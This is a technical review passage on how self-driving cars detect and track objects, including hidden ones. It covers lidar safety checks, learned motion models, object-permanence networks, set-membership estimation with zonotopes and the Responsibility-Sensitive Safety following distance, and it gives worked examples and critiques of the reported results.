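All of these methods need a first detection. If the detector has never reported the stopped car, there is no track to maintain, no belief to update and no predicted position to search. The nine-miss allowance does not apply either, because the ego vehicle never starts braking. Learned memories of hidden objects also have to start from an observation.

Motro and Ghosh's tracker keeps a map of how many undetected vehicles to expect in each area. The tracker uses the map to interpret a first detection, but the planner cannot use it to determine that a particular car is there. Finding that car requires either a different detection method or a closer look at the right place.

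### Perception Simplex: a lidar check with known limits

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a second, much simpler detector to a self-driving car. The main software, Baidu's Apollo 5.0 in the tests, does the driving. The second detector looks for anything that stands up from the road, without trying to identify it. It uses a geometric lidar method called Depth Clustering and needs no earlier observations to find an obstacle.

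A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. For each direction, Depth Clustering starts with the lowest laser and calculates the slope between each point and the next one up. On a flat road the slope is close to 0°, and on an upright surface it is 90°. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the program treats that point and all those above it as an obstacle.

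The method uses only geometry, so Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it must find. If two neighbouring lasers hit an upright surface, the slope rises from 0° to 90° in at most two steps, so at least one step must be 45° or more, far above the threshold. The gaps between the lasers widen with distance, so a more distant obstacle must be taller for two lasers to hit it. For the main lidar on Waymo's research vehicles, the minimum height stays below 0.5 m out to 75 m. Nobody has a comparable proof for the neural networks in the main software.

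A safety program then checks whether the main software's object list accounts for each obstacle. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the ego vehicle could hit it before stopping, the program applies the brakes. In the stopped-car scenario, the program could brake as soon as the tracker dropped the car, or at the start if the main detector had never reported it.

The ego vehicle must also be slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If that distance, less a small margin, is D, the maximum deceleration is a and the computing delay is L, the highest safe speed v satisfies

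D = v·L + v² / (2a)

In the simulated test car, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds. For the rear of an ordinary car, 0.75 m high, the limit was 17.71 m/s (about 40 mph), with a stopping distance of 21 m. The assumed delay was optimistic, since the two safety programs together took up to 0.048 seconds in the paper's measurements. Using the measured delay lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. Adding a wait of up to 0.1 seconds for the next lidar scan would lower it to about 16.7 m/s.

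Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar method on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison matched 7,402. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the method had split into several boxes, which left no real misses. The result is impressive, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement of those 163 cases.

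They then ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, and deleted that vehicle from the main software's output in a third of them. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as if the ego vehicle had braked fully from the first moment. Above the limit, it crashed more often than it would have with immediate full braking.

The guarantee has several gaps:

- **Moving objects:** It covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a car that crosses the road or approaches head-on. In a companion paper, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), the same group says that the system must assume a high speed for any obstacle whose speed it cannot determine reliably.
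- **Weather:** By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The safe speed in the test set-up would fall to about 12 m/s in haze and below 4 m/s in dense fog.
- **Later processing:** The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road. The program also filters out noise and groups the remaining points, and an error there could still remove a real obstacle.

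The evidence on needless braking is limited. The paper compares the car's speed with and without the safety program in only one scenario, where the car starts at 1 m/s with an obstacle in the next lane. False detections caused some extra braking but had little effect on speed. This test does not show how often the system would brake hard unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

### A second look where an object would change the plan

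Perception Simplex checks everything around the car with a different detector. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (November 2026), Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues use the same detector twice, but to save computing power they choose carefully where to look the second time. Running a detector on a whole camera image at high resolution takes a lot of computation, while a low-resolution image can hide small or distant objects.

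The method works in five steps:

1. The detector processes a low-resolution copy of the whole image, and the planner chooses an action: keep going, slow down or brake hard.
2. The program places a hypothetical vehicle at many positions on the road and checks at which of them it would change the planner's action.
3. The detector examines the part of the image that contains those positions at a higher resolution. It also re-examines the detections that justify the current action, because one of them may be false or in the wrong place.
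4. The program combines the old and new detections, and the planner chooses again.
5. If the new action makes other places important, the program repeats the process, up to three times.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 m/s. Its planner slows down if stopping in time requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², and brakes hard if it requires at least 3.5 m/s². A stationary object would change the action from "keep going" if it were in the car's path and less than 50 m away. If the car is already slowing down, only an object within about 14 m would make it brake hard, so the area to check is much smaller. An object on the pavement would not change the car's action, so the detector does not look there again.

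The method also uses some past information: it first re-examines the places where an object justified the planner's action in the previous frame. So if a car ahead disappears from the low-resolution image, the detector examines the car's last position in more detail before the planner acts on its absence.

Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, for certain planners, the final action is exactly the one the planner would choose if the whole image were examined at high resolution. A group of objects must not affect the action if none of them would affect it alone, and the planner must choose the same action when given only the detections that justify it. Their braking planner meets both conditions. The proof also requires the detector to give the same results on part of an image as on the whole, and the second look to cover every relevant object. These last two conditions hold only approximately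 for real images.

The method was tested on recordings from three public driving datasets. It used about a quarter of the pixels needed to inspect the whole image at high resolution. In the table, a "relevant" object is one that would by itself require the car to brake.

| Dataset | Frames with the same action as whole-image inspection | Relevant objects missed at low resolution but found by the method | Required braking episodes caught by the method | Required braking episodes caught by whole-image inspection |
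|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 98.7% | 41% | 67% | 69% |
| Argoverse 2 | 98.2% | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Argoverse-HD | 97.5% | 75% | 49% | 52% |

The first column makes the method look better than it is, because most frames require no braking and even the low-resolution image led to the same action in 79% to 93% of them. The second column is more informative. The method found 85% to 97% of the missed objects that whole-image inspection could find, so it was inspecting the right parts of the image. The detector also missed most of the remaining objects at high resolution. The method found only 24% to 45% of the missed pedestrians and cyclists.

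The second look uses the same neural network, so if the network persistently fails to detect an unusual car, the second look can miss it too. Perception Simplex handles this case better because its lidar method can detect an object without recognising it. However, the second look needs only a camera, and it does not require the self-driving car to stop whenever the two detectors disagree.

Pham Cong and colleagues also let the method control the brakes in CARLA on 155 routes, with three runs of each. It braked hard unnecessarily 3.1 times per run, compared with 4.0 times for whole-image inspection, which is still far too often for a car carrying passengers. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs instead of 1.1%, a difference of only about three runs out of 465.

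## Learned motion models and learned memory of hidden objects

The trackers described so far mostly predict motion with hand-written rules, and keep a missing object for a time that engineers chose. A neural network can learn both from recorded drives. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between where it predicts each road user will go next and where that road user actually went. The network can pick up patterns that a constant-velocity model misses, such as cars slowing before a junction.

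The drawback of a learned motion model is that nobody knows exactly what it assumes. An engineer can calculate in advance how far a constant-velocity prediction will stray when a car turns. To find the same error for a learned model, the engineer has to test it, and the test is informative only if it includes that kind of motion.

### Learning parts of a Kalman filter

The smallest change is to keep the Kalman filter and learn some of its parts. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) groups these filters by what a neural network supplies: a correction to the filter's estimate, the parameters of its model, or the Kalman gain.

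*Stable at Any Speed* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output the noise settings Q, R and P from the ego vehicle's speed and the size of the detected box. The reasoning is that objects shift further across the camera image between frames when the ego vehicle drives fast, so one fixed setting cannot suit every speed. On KITTI's camera images, the tracker scored 79.6 on HOTA, a 100-point measure of detecting objects and keeping their identities, compared with 74.5 for the hand-tuned tracker whose detections it used. The gains in 3D tracking were smaller, at 0.5 points on KITTI and 2.2 points on a different measure on nuScenes.

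In one of the paper's tests, the researchers multiplied the speed by a random number, which makes it nearly useless, yet the score fell only to 78.8. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than speed, perhaps better noise settings.

*CDKF-Track* goes further and learns both the motion and the gain:

prediction = previous estimate + β·Δ

new estimate = prediction + G·(z − prediction)

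Here Δ is the change in state that a network predicts from the track's recent history, and G is a learned gain. The factor β steadies the prediction when the track is new or detections are missing.

The tests used detections pooled from two cars driving near each other. The learned filter followed 83.9% of objects for more than 80% of their time in the scene, compared with 68.1% for a hand-written tracker. But its overall tracking score was lower, 64.8 against 82.1, because both cars often detected the same object and the filter tracked the duplicates. Removing duplicates raised the score to 82.2, and further processing raised it to 85.1. The hand-written tracker was tested without these steps, so the comparison does not show how much the learned motion contributed.

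More accurate position estimates also do not guarantee a better gate. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering* warns that judging these filters only by accuracy ignores the uncertainty of their estimates, which a gate depends on. A filter that learns G directly no longer needs P, and *CDKF-Track* matches detections to tracks by how well their boxes fit instead of using P. Gong and colleagues' network sets a new P after every update, so P no longer shrinks as consistent detections accumulate. A 99% gate built on such a P might keep more than 99% of true detections, or far fewer.

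Some of the benefit may be available without learning. *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025) describes a filter that shifts weight between the components of its motion model as an object's motion changes. It consistently beat a plain Kalman filter, by a large margin when objects stayed hidden for a long time.

### Forecasts constrained by a kinematic model

A network that predicts positions directly can produce a path that no car could drive, such as a sudden jump sideways. Zheng, Son and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Stochastic Kinematic Models for Probabilistic Motion Forecasting in Traffic*, prevent this by having the network predict quantities such as acceleration a and steering angle δ. The bicycle model, a standard simplified model of a car, then turns these into positions. For a car of length L, each time step changes the state as follows:

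x → x + v·cos θ·Δt

y → y + v·sin θ·Δt

θ → θ + (v·tan δ / L)·Δt

v → v + a·Δt

The same kind of calculation carries the uncertainty forward, so uncertainty about the car's current speed becomes growing uncertainty about its future position. Earlier methods constrained only the average path, not the spread the network predicted around it.

Zheng and colleagues tried four versions that differ in what the network predicts. Trained on all of Waymo's public motion dataset, the best version raised mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1) only from 0.387 to 0.391. With 1% of the training data, the best version raised it from 0.170 to 0.193, and the error of the closest forecast eight seconds ahead fell from 3.8 m to 2.7 m.

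With enough data, the network learns how cars move without the equations, which help mainly when data are scarce. Zheng and colleagues point out that U-turns are rare even in large datasets. Their evidence that the equations help with such rare manoeuvres is indirect, because they shrank the whole dataset instead of testing those manoeuvres separately.

The equations also do not limit a or δ, so a designer who wants to rule out a braking rate of 30 m/s² must add that limit. The bicycle model moves every vehicle along its heading, so it would have failed for the towed pickup in Phoenix.

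### How BeyondSight remembers hidden actors

Some newer driving systems have no separate tracker. Instead, a single "end-to-end" network takes in camera images and outputs a planned path. When an actor (a road user or other movable object) disappears from the images, it tends to disappear from the network's internal list of actors too.

An early remedy, described in *Object Permanence in Object Detection Leveraging Temporal Priors at Inference Time* (Fürst, Bhugra and colleagues, 2022), was to feed a detector's past detections back to it as places to look again. On videos of pedestrians, this improved detection by an average of 10.3 points out of 100. Adding an ordinary Kalman filter after the detector gained 4.7 points on average but lost 13.3 on one video. Even with its past detections, the detector needed some sign of the person in the current image, so it could still lose someone who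 was completely hidden.

Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSight*, remove that requirement. They count an actor as observable if at least one lidar or radar return comes from it, and define object permanence as a rule that holds for every actor and every moment:

- **if** the actor is unobservable now but was observable at some earlier time,
- **then** the system must still hold a representation of it.

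The rule has no time limit, so taken literally it also covers a car that drove away ten minutes ago. It does not cover a pedestrian who has been behind a van since before the ego vehicle arrived.

BeyondSight builds on an existing end-to-end network called SparseDrive, which represents each actor by a set of numbers called a query. For every new frame, it updates the queries in three steps:

1. The prior decoder moves the queries from the previous frame forward in time, using learned motion and no image.
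2. The observation decoder compares these queries, and new ones for actors that may have just appeared, with the current camera images.
3. The fusion decoder takes the more confident of the two versions of each actor and refines it. It also estimates whether the actor is currently observable.

This resembles the predict and update steps of a Kalman filter, but the third step selects either memory or observation instead of weighting them by their uncertainty. Papais and colleagues say that the queries are not calibrated probabilities. The system therefore has no gate with a known rejection rate, and a high-confidence memory can override a correct low-confidence detection.

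### Training labels for objects that no sensor detects

To learn this behaviour, the network needs examples of where hidden actors were. Papais and colleagues added about 396,000 boxes to the 932,000 in nuScenes, from three sources:

- **Boxes without sensor returns (266,000):** nuScenes already contained these, but training and testing normally leave them out.
- **Interpolated boxes (11,000):** If an actor disappeared and came back, the researchers filled the gap with a path of constant turn rate and acceleration that fits both ends.
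- **Extrapolated boxes (119,000):** If an actor never came back, a separate forecasting network predicted its path. For actors that were almost stationary, or when the forecast was doubtful, the researchers used a simple kinematic formula.

They then rejected or clipped paths with sudden jumps in speed or heading. BeyondSight itself never sees these completed paths while driving.

To check the labels, the researchers hid stretches of real tracks and reconstructed them. The average error was 0.14 m for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 m for gaps of four to six seconds. About half of the actors were stationary, and their average error was 0.05 m, compared with 1.09 m for actors moving in a straight line.

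### What BeyondSight gains, and how many ghosts it remembers

The headline result is that mean average precision for hidden actors rose from 0 to 0.249. The zero is not a fair baseline, because nobody had trained SparseDrive to report hidden actors. The paper also gives results for intermediate versions:

| System | Labels used in training | Score for hidden actors |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Standard | 0 |
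| SparseDrive with prior and fusion decoders | Standard | 0 |
| SparseDrive | With hidden actors | 0.021 |
| SparseDrive with prior decoder | With hidden actors | 0.126 |
| SparseDrive with prior and fusion decoders | With hidden actors | 0.194 |
| Full BeyondSight | With hidden actors | 0.249 |

A fair comparison is therefore 0.021 against 0.249, still a large improvement. Neither the new labels nor the new decoders help much alone.

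The scoring is also lenient about position. The permitted distance between prediction and label grows with the time an actor has been hidden and with its last observed speed. For a car moving at 10 m/s when it disappeared, the permitted distance grows by about 4 m in two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane.

The results get worse the longer an actor stays hidden:

| Time hidden | Hidden actors that BeyondSight still remembers | Remembered hidden actors that match no real one |
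|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 s | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 s | 35% | 98% |

Even in the first two seconds, there are almost six false memories for every correct one, and after four seconds there are about fifty, so a car that braked for all of them could hardly drive.

Most of the false memories probably have low confidence. The standard nuScenes score counts remembered hidden actors as false detections, yet BeyondSight scored slightly higher on it than SparseDrive, 0.427 against 0.415. Average precision ranks detections by confidence, so low-confidence false detections lower the score only slightly. But a planner needs a confidence threshold to filter them out, and a high threshold would also remove some of the real hidden actors.

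The planned paths did improve, with their average distance from the human driver's path falling from 0.61 m to 0.54 m. This suggests that the false memories did not often disturb the planner. In 600 scenes where a hidden actor came close to the planned path, the distance fell from 0.64 m to 0.56 m. The collision rate in those scenes fell from 0.163% to 0.08%, but with 600 scenes that is a difference of less than one collision. All these tests compare plans with recordings, so they do not show what would happen if the system controlled the car.

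### TRIM: looking for missed objects inside the detector

TRIM, by Yatbaz and colleagues, monitors a lidar detector for signs that it is missing an object, even one it has never reported. Rather than predicting motion, TRIM learns how the detector's internal signals, called activations, change over several frames when the detector misses an object.

An activation map shows how strongly one feature of the network responds at each place around the car. TRIM reduces each map to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes these values from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds and estimates the probability that the detector is now missing at least one road user in a strip 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car.

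Yatbaz and colleagues report two main measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen frame with a miss than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The second is the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, which is the share of error-free frames that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the frames with a miss. Using four frames cut this rate from 0.818 to 0.759.

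Of the 6,019 frames in the test set, 918 contained a miss. At 95% recall, the monitor catches about 872 of them and raises about 3,870 false alarms. It therefore gives an alarm in 79% of all frames, and only 18% of the alarms are right. Since 15% of all frames contain a miss anyway, an alarm adds little information. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 4% of the frames without one contain a miss. If the threshold is raised until the monitor catches only half of the misses, 27% of its alarms are right.

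A car that rejected the detector's output at every alarm would have no perception most of the time. Rejection would also not correct a missed object, because there is no detection to reject and TRIM does not indicate where the object is. An alarm could at most trigger another check or make the planner slightly more cautious. Yatbaz and colleagues likewise recommend combining TRIM with other evidence.

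TRIM predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as current ones. The researchers suggest that persistent errors may partly explain this.

### Rare motion

The main objection to learned motion models is that they are weakest on rare motion, which is also where rejecting a correct detection is most dangerous. Training usually reduces the average error, and rare events barely affect an average. If one training example in 10,000 shows an emergency stop, and the model's prediction for it is wrong by 3.5 m, that adds only 0.35 mm to the average error. Training therefore does almost nothing to improve the model's predictions of emergency stops.

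A model that predicts ordinary motion better can make the problem worse. In the earlier example of a car that brakes while out of sight, the gate rejected the correct detection, which scored 49. If a learned model reduced the prediction's standard deviation from 0.3 m to 0.1 m because its predictions are usually right, the same detection would score 72. The gate would also narrow from 1.3 m to 1.1 m on either side of the prediction, so it would reject milder braking too.

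BeyondSight's labels add to this bias. They assume that hidden actors move smoothly, and Papais and colleagues exclude sudden stops and turns behind an obstacle from the dataset's scope. Only the 11,000 interpolated boxes come from gaps after which the actor reappeared, confirming where it had gone. The network therefore has little chance to learn that a hidden car may brake hard.

Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, try to learn from reappearances alone, without labels. Their system freezes its record of what a hidden object looks like, keeps updating the object's estimated position, and learns from where the object comes back into view. But such events are scarce in driving data. They found only 39 suitable occlusions of cars in KITTI, too few for training, so they trained on visible cars treated as hidden. In tests on the real occlusions, iSEE recovered the right car 48%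 of the time, compared with 29% for the system it builds on and 87% for a tracker trained with labels.

Most of the tests used computer-generated scenes of simple objects. With a fixed camera, iSEE roughly located an object hidden behind another in 81% of frames, compared with 58% for assuming the object stayed where it was last visible. With a moving camera, as is normal for a car, the figures were 54% and 51%.

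Paudel and colleagues list five ways the predicted position fails and two ways the system confuses one object with another. The table gives the driving equivalent of each, with an assessment of whether limits on speed and acceleration would reveal the error.

| Failure | Example on the road | Would physical limits reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: the memory stays still while the object moves | A cyclist rides on behind a parked van, but the memory stays where the cyclist disappeared | Only if the object was too fast to stop there |
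| Wrong way: the memory drifts to the wrong place | The memory of a hidden car turns off while the car drives straight on | Only if the turn is too sharp |
| Phantom: the memory moves while the object stays still | A hidden parked car seems to pull out | Only if it speeds up too quickly |
| Box too small | The memory of a lorry covers only its cab | No |
| Wrong object from the start | The memory follows the van instead of the pedestrian behind it | No |
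| Early release: the memory attaches to another object while the first is still hidden | The memory of a hidden pedestrian passes to another one nearby | Only if the position jumps too far |
| Lookalike: the memory attaches to a similar object | The memory of a hidden car passes to a similar car in the next lane | Only if the position jumps too far |

Supporters of learned models can reply that physical limits should determine what the software rejects, while the learned model only ranks the remaining possibilities. If the hidden car can brake or accelerate at up to 7 m/s², it can be anywhere from 16.5 m to 23.5 m away after one second. The tracker would accept the detection at 16.5 m, however low a probability the learned model assigns it. The same limits can also correct some errors in the learned memory. A car moving at 10 m/s when it disappears from view needs at least 7 m to stop, so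 a memory that keeps it at the spot where it disappeared must be wrong.

This works well to avoid rejecting true detections, but it gives up much of the learned model's ability to reject false ones. The doubtful detection at 22 m also lies within the limits, and after two seconds the range of possible positions is 28 m long. Limits are less useful for pedestrians, who can stop almost at once, so a frozen memory of a pedestrian always looks possible. The limits must also be wide enough to include all real motion. The 7 m/s² limit in Intel's monitor, for example, excludes some real emergency stops.

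## Keeping every state that the observations and the motion limits allow

A Kalman filter gives the planner the most likely state of an object. Set-membership estimation keeps every state the object could be in, given limits on its motion and on the sensor's error. It does not rank these states, but as long as the limits hold, the true state is among them.

*Set-Membership Estimation in Shared Situational Awareness for Automated Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (Narri, Alanwar and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for a self-driving bus from the Swedish manufacturer Scania. *Shared Situational Awareness with V2X Communication and Set-membership Estimation* (Narri, Alanwar and colleagues, 2023) tried it on a test track. In both papers, vehicles and roadside units share their detections by radio, so the ego vehicle can learn of a pedestrian its own sensors cannot detect.

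### Predict, measure and intersect

The method repeats three steps for each road user:

1. Take every state that was possible a moment ago and calculate the reachable set, which contains every state that could follow.
2. Find all the states consistent with the new reading, given the largest error the sensor can make.
3. Keep only the states that belong to both sets.

Suppose the ego vehicle is standing still. A car ahead is 20 to 21 m away and moving off at 8 to 10 m/s, and its acceleration can be anywhere from −7 to +4 m/s². After t seconds, its distance lies between these limits:

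nearest = 20 + 8·t − ½·7·t²

farthest = 21 + 10·t + ½·4·t²

After half a second, the car is between 23.1 and 26.5 m away. The table shows how three possible reports from the detector change this range.

| Reading | Distances consistent with the reading | Distances that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 26.3 ± 0.5 m | 25.8 to 26.8 m | 25.8 to 26.5 m |
| None | All | 23.1 to 26.5 m |
| 28 ± 0.5 m | 27.5 to 28.5 m | None |

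The first reading also narrows the range of speeds. Without it, the car's speed could be anywhere from 4.5 to 12 m/s. With it, the lowest possible speed rises to 8.1 m/s, because a car that is already 25.8 m away cannot have braked hard for long. The software can narrow the range this way only if it stores position and speed together as one region, because two separate ranges don't record which speeds are possible at each position.

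When the detector reports nothing, the set grows but the car stays in it. After one second without a reading, the car could be 24.5 to 33 m away, and after two seconds 24.6 to 49 m. The near end hardly moves because a car doing 8 m/s can stop within 4.6 m, so the estimate of how close the car could be stays precise even as the range widens. The method never deletes the car's track just because a fixed time has passed. It needs other evidence that the car has left, such as lidar measurements of the empty road.

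The third reading leaves no possible state, so something must be wrong, but the calculation doesn't show what. The detection could be false or belong to another car. The sensor's error could exceed 0.5 m, the starting range could have been wrong, or the car could have exceeded the acceleration limit. The last explanation would require the car to accelerate at 12 m/s² or more, which ordinary cars cannot do, so the acceleration limit is probably not at fault, though this judgement relies on knowledge of cars that is not in the calculation.

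A correct reading can also rule out every state that the motion limits allow. Suppose the car starts at 20 m and 8 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s², about what the police measured for the Volvo in Tempe. After half a second it is 22.9 m away. A reading of 22.5 ± 0.5 m is correct, but the reachable set begins at 23.1 m, so no state fits both. If the software then discards the reading, it rejects a correct measurement, as the narrow gate did.

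Additional sensors can help find the cause. Narri and colleagues suggest treating a sensor as faulty if its readings repeatedly fall outside both the predicted set and the sets from two other sensors. By the same logic, if all the sensors agree with each other but not with the prediction, the motion limits are more likely to be wrong than the sensors. The 2021 paper illustrates fault detection with a diagram and leaves testing to later work.

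### Storing a set as a zonotope

With position and speed in two dimensions, the exact set soon becomes an awkward shape with many faces. Both papers therefore use zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of line segments called generators, g₁ to gₙ:

Z = { c + β₁·g₁ + … + βₙ·gₙ, with every β between −1 and 1 }

In a plane, a zonotope with two generators is a parallelogram, and one with more generators is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Predicting with a zonotope is exact and fast when the motion model is linear. The software multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, then adds new generators for the uncertainty in the motion.

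The intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, so the software replaces it with a slightly larger one that contains it. In one dimension, with a predicted centre c and half-width g, and a reading z with a maximum error r, the rule is

new centre = c + λ·(z − c)

new half-width = (1 − λ)·g + λ·r

This resembles the Kalman update, with λ in place of the gain. Every λ from 0 to 1 gives a range that contains the whole intersection, so the designer can choose the λ that makes the range smallest. For the reading of 26.3 m, λ = 1 gives the smallest range, 25.8 to 26.8 m, which is slightly wider than the exact intersection but excludes no possible value.

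The rule also returns a range even when the two sets do not overlap. For the reading of 28 m and λ = 0.5, it gives 25.3 to 27.5 m, which looks like a normal estimate. The software must test for an overlap before it applies the rule, or it will miss the contradiction.

The 2023 motion model includes position and speed but treats the heading as known. If the software assumed that the towed pickup in Phoenix was moving the way it pointed, it would have to allow for at least 0.34 m of unmodelled sideways motion every tenth of a second at 10 m/s to keep the true position in the set.

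### What the simulation and the track test showed

In the 2021 simulation, a bus approaches a zebra crossing while a parked truck hides part of the pavement. When there was no pedestrian, the bus averaged 75% of its normal speed using its own sensors, but never had to slow down when it also received detections from an oncoming vehicle or from two roadside units. When there was a pedestrian, detections from the oncoming vehicle hardly changed the bus's average speed, but they alerted the bus to the pedestrian earlier.

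The 2023 test used a parked vehicle and three connected ones: the ego vehicle, a moving neighbour, and a vehicle standing in for a roadside unit. The other two connected vehicles detected a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, and the ego vehicle placed the pedestrian on its own map. Narri and colleagues did not measure how accurate that position was, but they did compare the estimated sets for the other two connected vehicles with their true positions. Each vehicle had a true footprint of 28.1 m².

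| Vehicle | Ego vehicle's sensors | Shared detections | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving neighbour: area of the set | 40.8 m² | 42.9 m² | 42.0 m² |
| Moving neighbour: error of the centre | 0.23 m | 0.48 m | 0.30 m |
| Roadside unit: area of the set | 38.2 m² | 43.6 m² | 41.1 m² |
| Roadside unit: error of the centre | 0.17 m | 0.12 m | 0.04 m |

Both combined sets are larger than the ego vehicle's own, although adding information should make a set smaller. The cause is the formula that merges estimates from different vehicles, which takes a weighted average of their sets. This average always contains the sets' intersection, but by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result in geometry, its volume can never be less than that of the smallest set. The same problem appeared in the 2021 simulation, where sets of volume 50.3 and 123.1 combined into one of 94.0. Keeping only the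 smallest set would have been just as safe and more precise. The experiments are therefore better evidence for sharing detections of hidden people than for this way of merging estimates.

The 2023 system also treats overlapping sets as belonging to the same road user. If two pedestrians stand close together and each vehicle detects only one of them, the merged set can leave out a real person. The guarantee depends on this matching being correct and on every sensor error staying within its stated maximum.

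### Running one set for each feasible model

A single range of accelerations covers everything a driver might do, but it does not distinguish between kinds of behaviour. The software can instead maintain a separate set of possible states for each motion model, drop every model that the readings contradict, and take the union of the sets for the remaining models, called the feasible models.

The table applies this to the car that started 20 to 21 m away, using three models that together cover the same accelerations. The reading after half a second is again 26.3 ± 0.5 m.

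| Model | Acceleration | Predicted distance | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | −7 to −2 m/s² | 23.1 to 25.75 m | Contradicted |
| Steady | −2 to +1 m/s² | 23.75 to 26.1 m | 25.8 to 26.1 m |
| Accelerating | +1 to +4 m/s² | 24.1 to 26.5 m | 25.8 to 26.5 m |

The union is still 25.8 to 26.5 m, but the software has now ruled out that the car braked throughout that half second.

*Simultaneous Mode, State and Input Set-Valued Observers for Switched Nonlinear Systems* (Khajenejad and Yong, 2021) gives a general version of this method. A "mode" is a model that might be true, such as a model of a driver's intention or of a fault. Each mode has an observer, a program that estimates the state as if that mode were true. The observer's residual is the difference between the actual measurement and the one the observer predicted. The method eliminates a mode if its observer's residual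 is larger than it could be if that mode were true.

Khajenejad and Yong prove that this never eliminates the true mode, as long as the noise stays within its stated bounds. Calculating the exact largest residual would take too long, so they use a somewhat higher threshold that is quick to compute, and a false mode can remain if its residual is below that threshold. They give extra conditions under which every false mode is eventually eliminated.

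Their observers set no limit on the other driver's braking or steering and instead estimate these inputs from the measurements. This works only if the inputs affect the measurements clearly enough. During a run of missed detections there are no measurements of the other vehicle, so a car would again need limits on acceleration.

The proof also assumes that the true mode never changes, and the method never restores an eliminated mode. That suits a permanent fault but not a driver, who may brake a moment after the reading in the example eliminates the braking model. *Simultaneous Mode, Input and State Estimation for Switched Linear Stochastic Systems* (2016) treats a driver at a junction as inattentive, malicious or cautious and lets the driver switch between these intentions, but it assumes random noise instead of strict bounds. A set-based version for traffic would need to restart every model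 from the current union at each step. This would keep the information about the car's position and speed without assuming anything about what the driver will do next.

A set-based tracker can reveal errors in a motion model that a Kalman filter would miss. In the Phoenix example, most detections passed the filter's gate even though the model wrongly predicted that the pickup was moving sideways at 3.4 m/s. Suppose a set-based tracker uses the same model, with no allowance for other sideways motion, and each reading has an error of at most 0.5 m. Two readings taken 0.6 seconds apart must then contradict the model, because it predicts a shift of just over 2 m and measurement error can explain at most 2 m. But if the designer allows 0.34 m of unexplained motion per tenth of a second, which would keep the pickup's true position in the set, the readings never contradict the model and the software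 can't detect that it is wrong.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The limits on acceleration and braking have to come from somewhere. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety builds them into rules for how a careful driver should behave. Its best-known rule says how far the ego vehicle must stay behind another car. The calculation assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the limits allow, while the ego vehicle accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes:

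d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, and u is the speed of the car ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the ego vehicle's maximum possible acceleration during that time. The ego vehicle then brakes at b or harder, and the car ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s². The first three terms add up to 54.4 m, which is how far the ego vehicle travels before it stops. The last term subtracts the distance the car ahead covers while it brakes. If the ego vehicle overestimates the speed of the car ahead by e, the calculated safe distance is too short by

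(2·u·e + e²) / (2·B)

The table shows the effect of a 3 m/s error in either direction.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Speed correct (20 m/s) | Speed too high (23 m/s) | Speed too low (17 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 25.8 m | 16.6 m | 33.7 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34.4 m | 27.9 m | 39.9 m |
| No limit | 54.4 m | 54.4 m | 54.4 m |

With a limit of 7 m/s², an error of 3 m/s removes 9.2 m, more than a third of the safe distance. In the worst case the rule is meant to cover, the ego vehicle would hit the car ahead at about 9 m/s. Intel's monitor, which is meant to protect this calculation, would probably miss an error of this size if it persisted. With a set estimate, the planner can use the lowest speed in the set instead of relying on one doubtful speed.

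The last row treats the car ahead as if it could stop instantly. Errors in its estimated speed then make no difference, but the ego vehicle needs a gap of 2.7 seconds, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, because assuming a high braking limit is rarely wrong but makes the ego vehicle extremely defensive. They argue that regulators should set the values, because these determine what one driver may assume about another.

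Their proof that a car following the rule never hits the car ahead assumes the measured speeds and distances are correct, and they deal with sensing errors separately. They argue that ordinary measurement errors should seldom matter, because a comfortable ride normally keeps the car well away from the minimum distance. That holds for a car following 40 m behind in the example above, but not in dense traffic, where the car may be close to the minimum.

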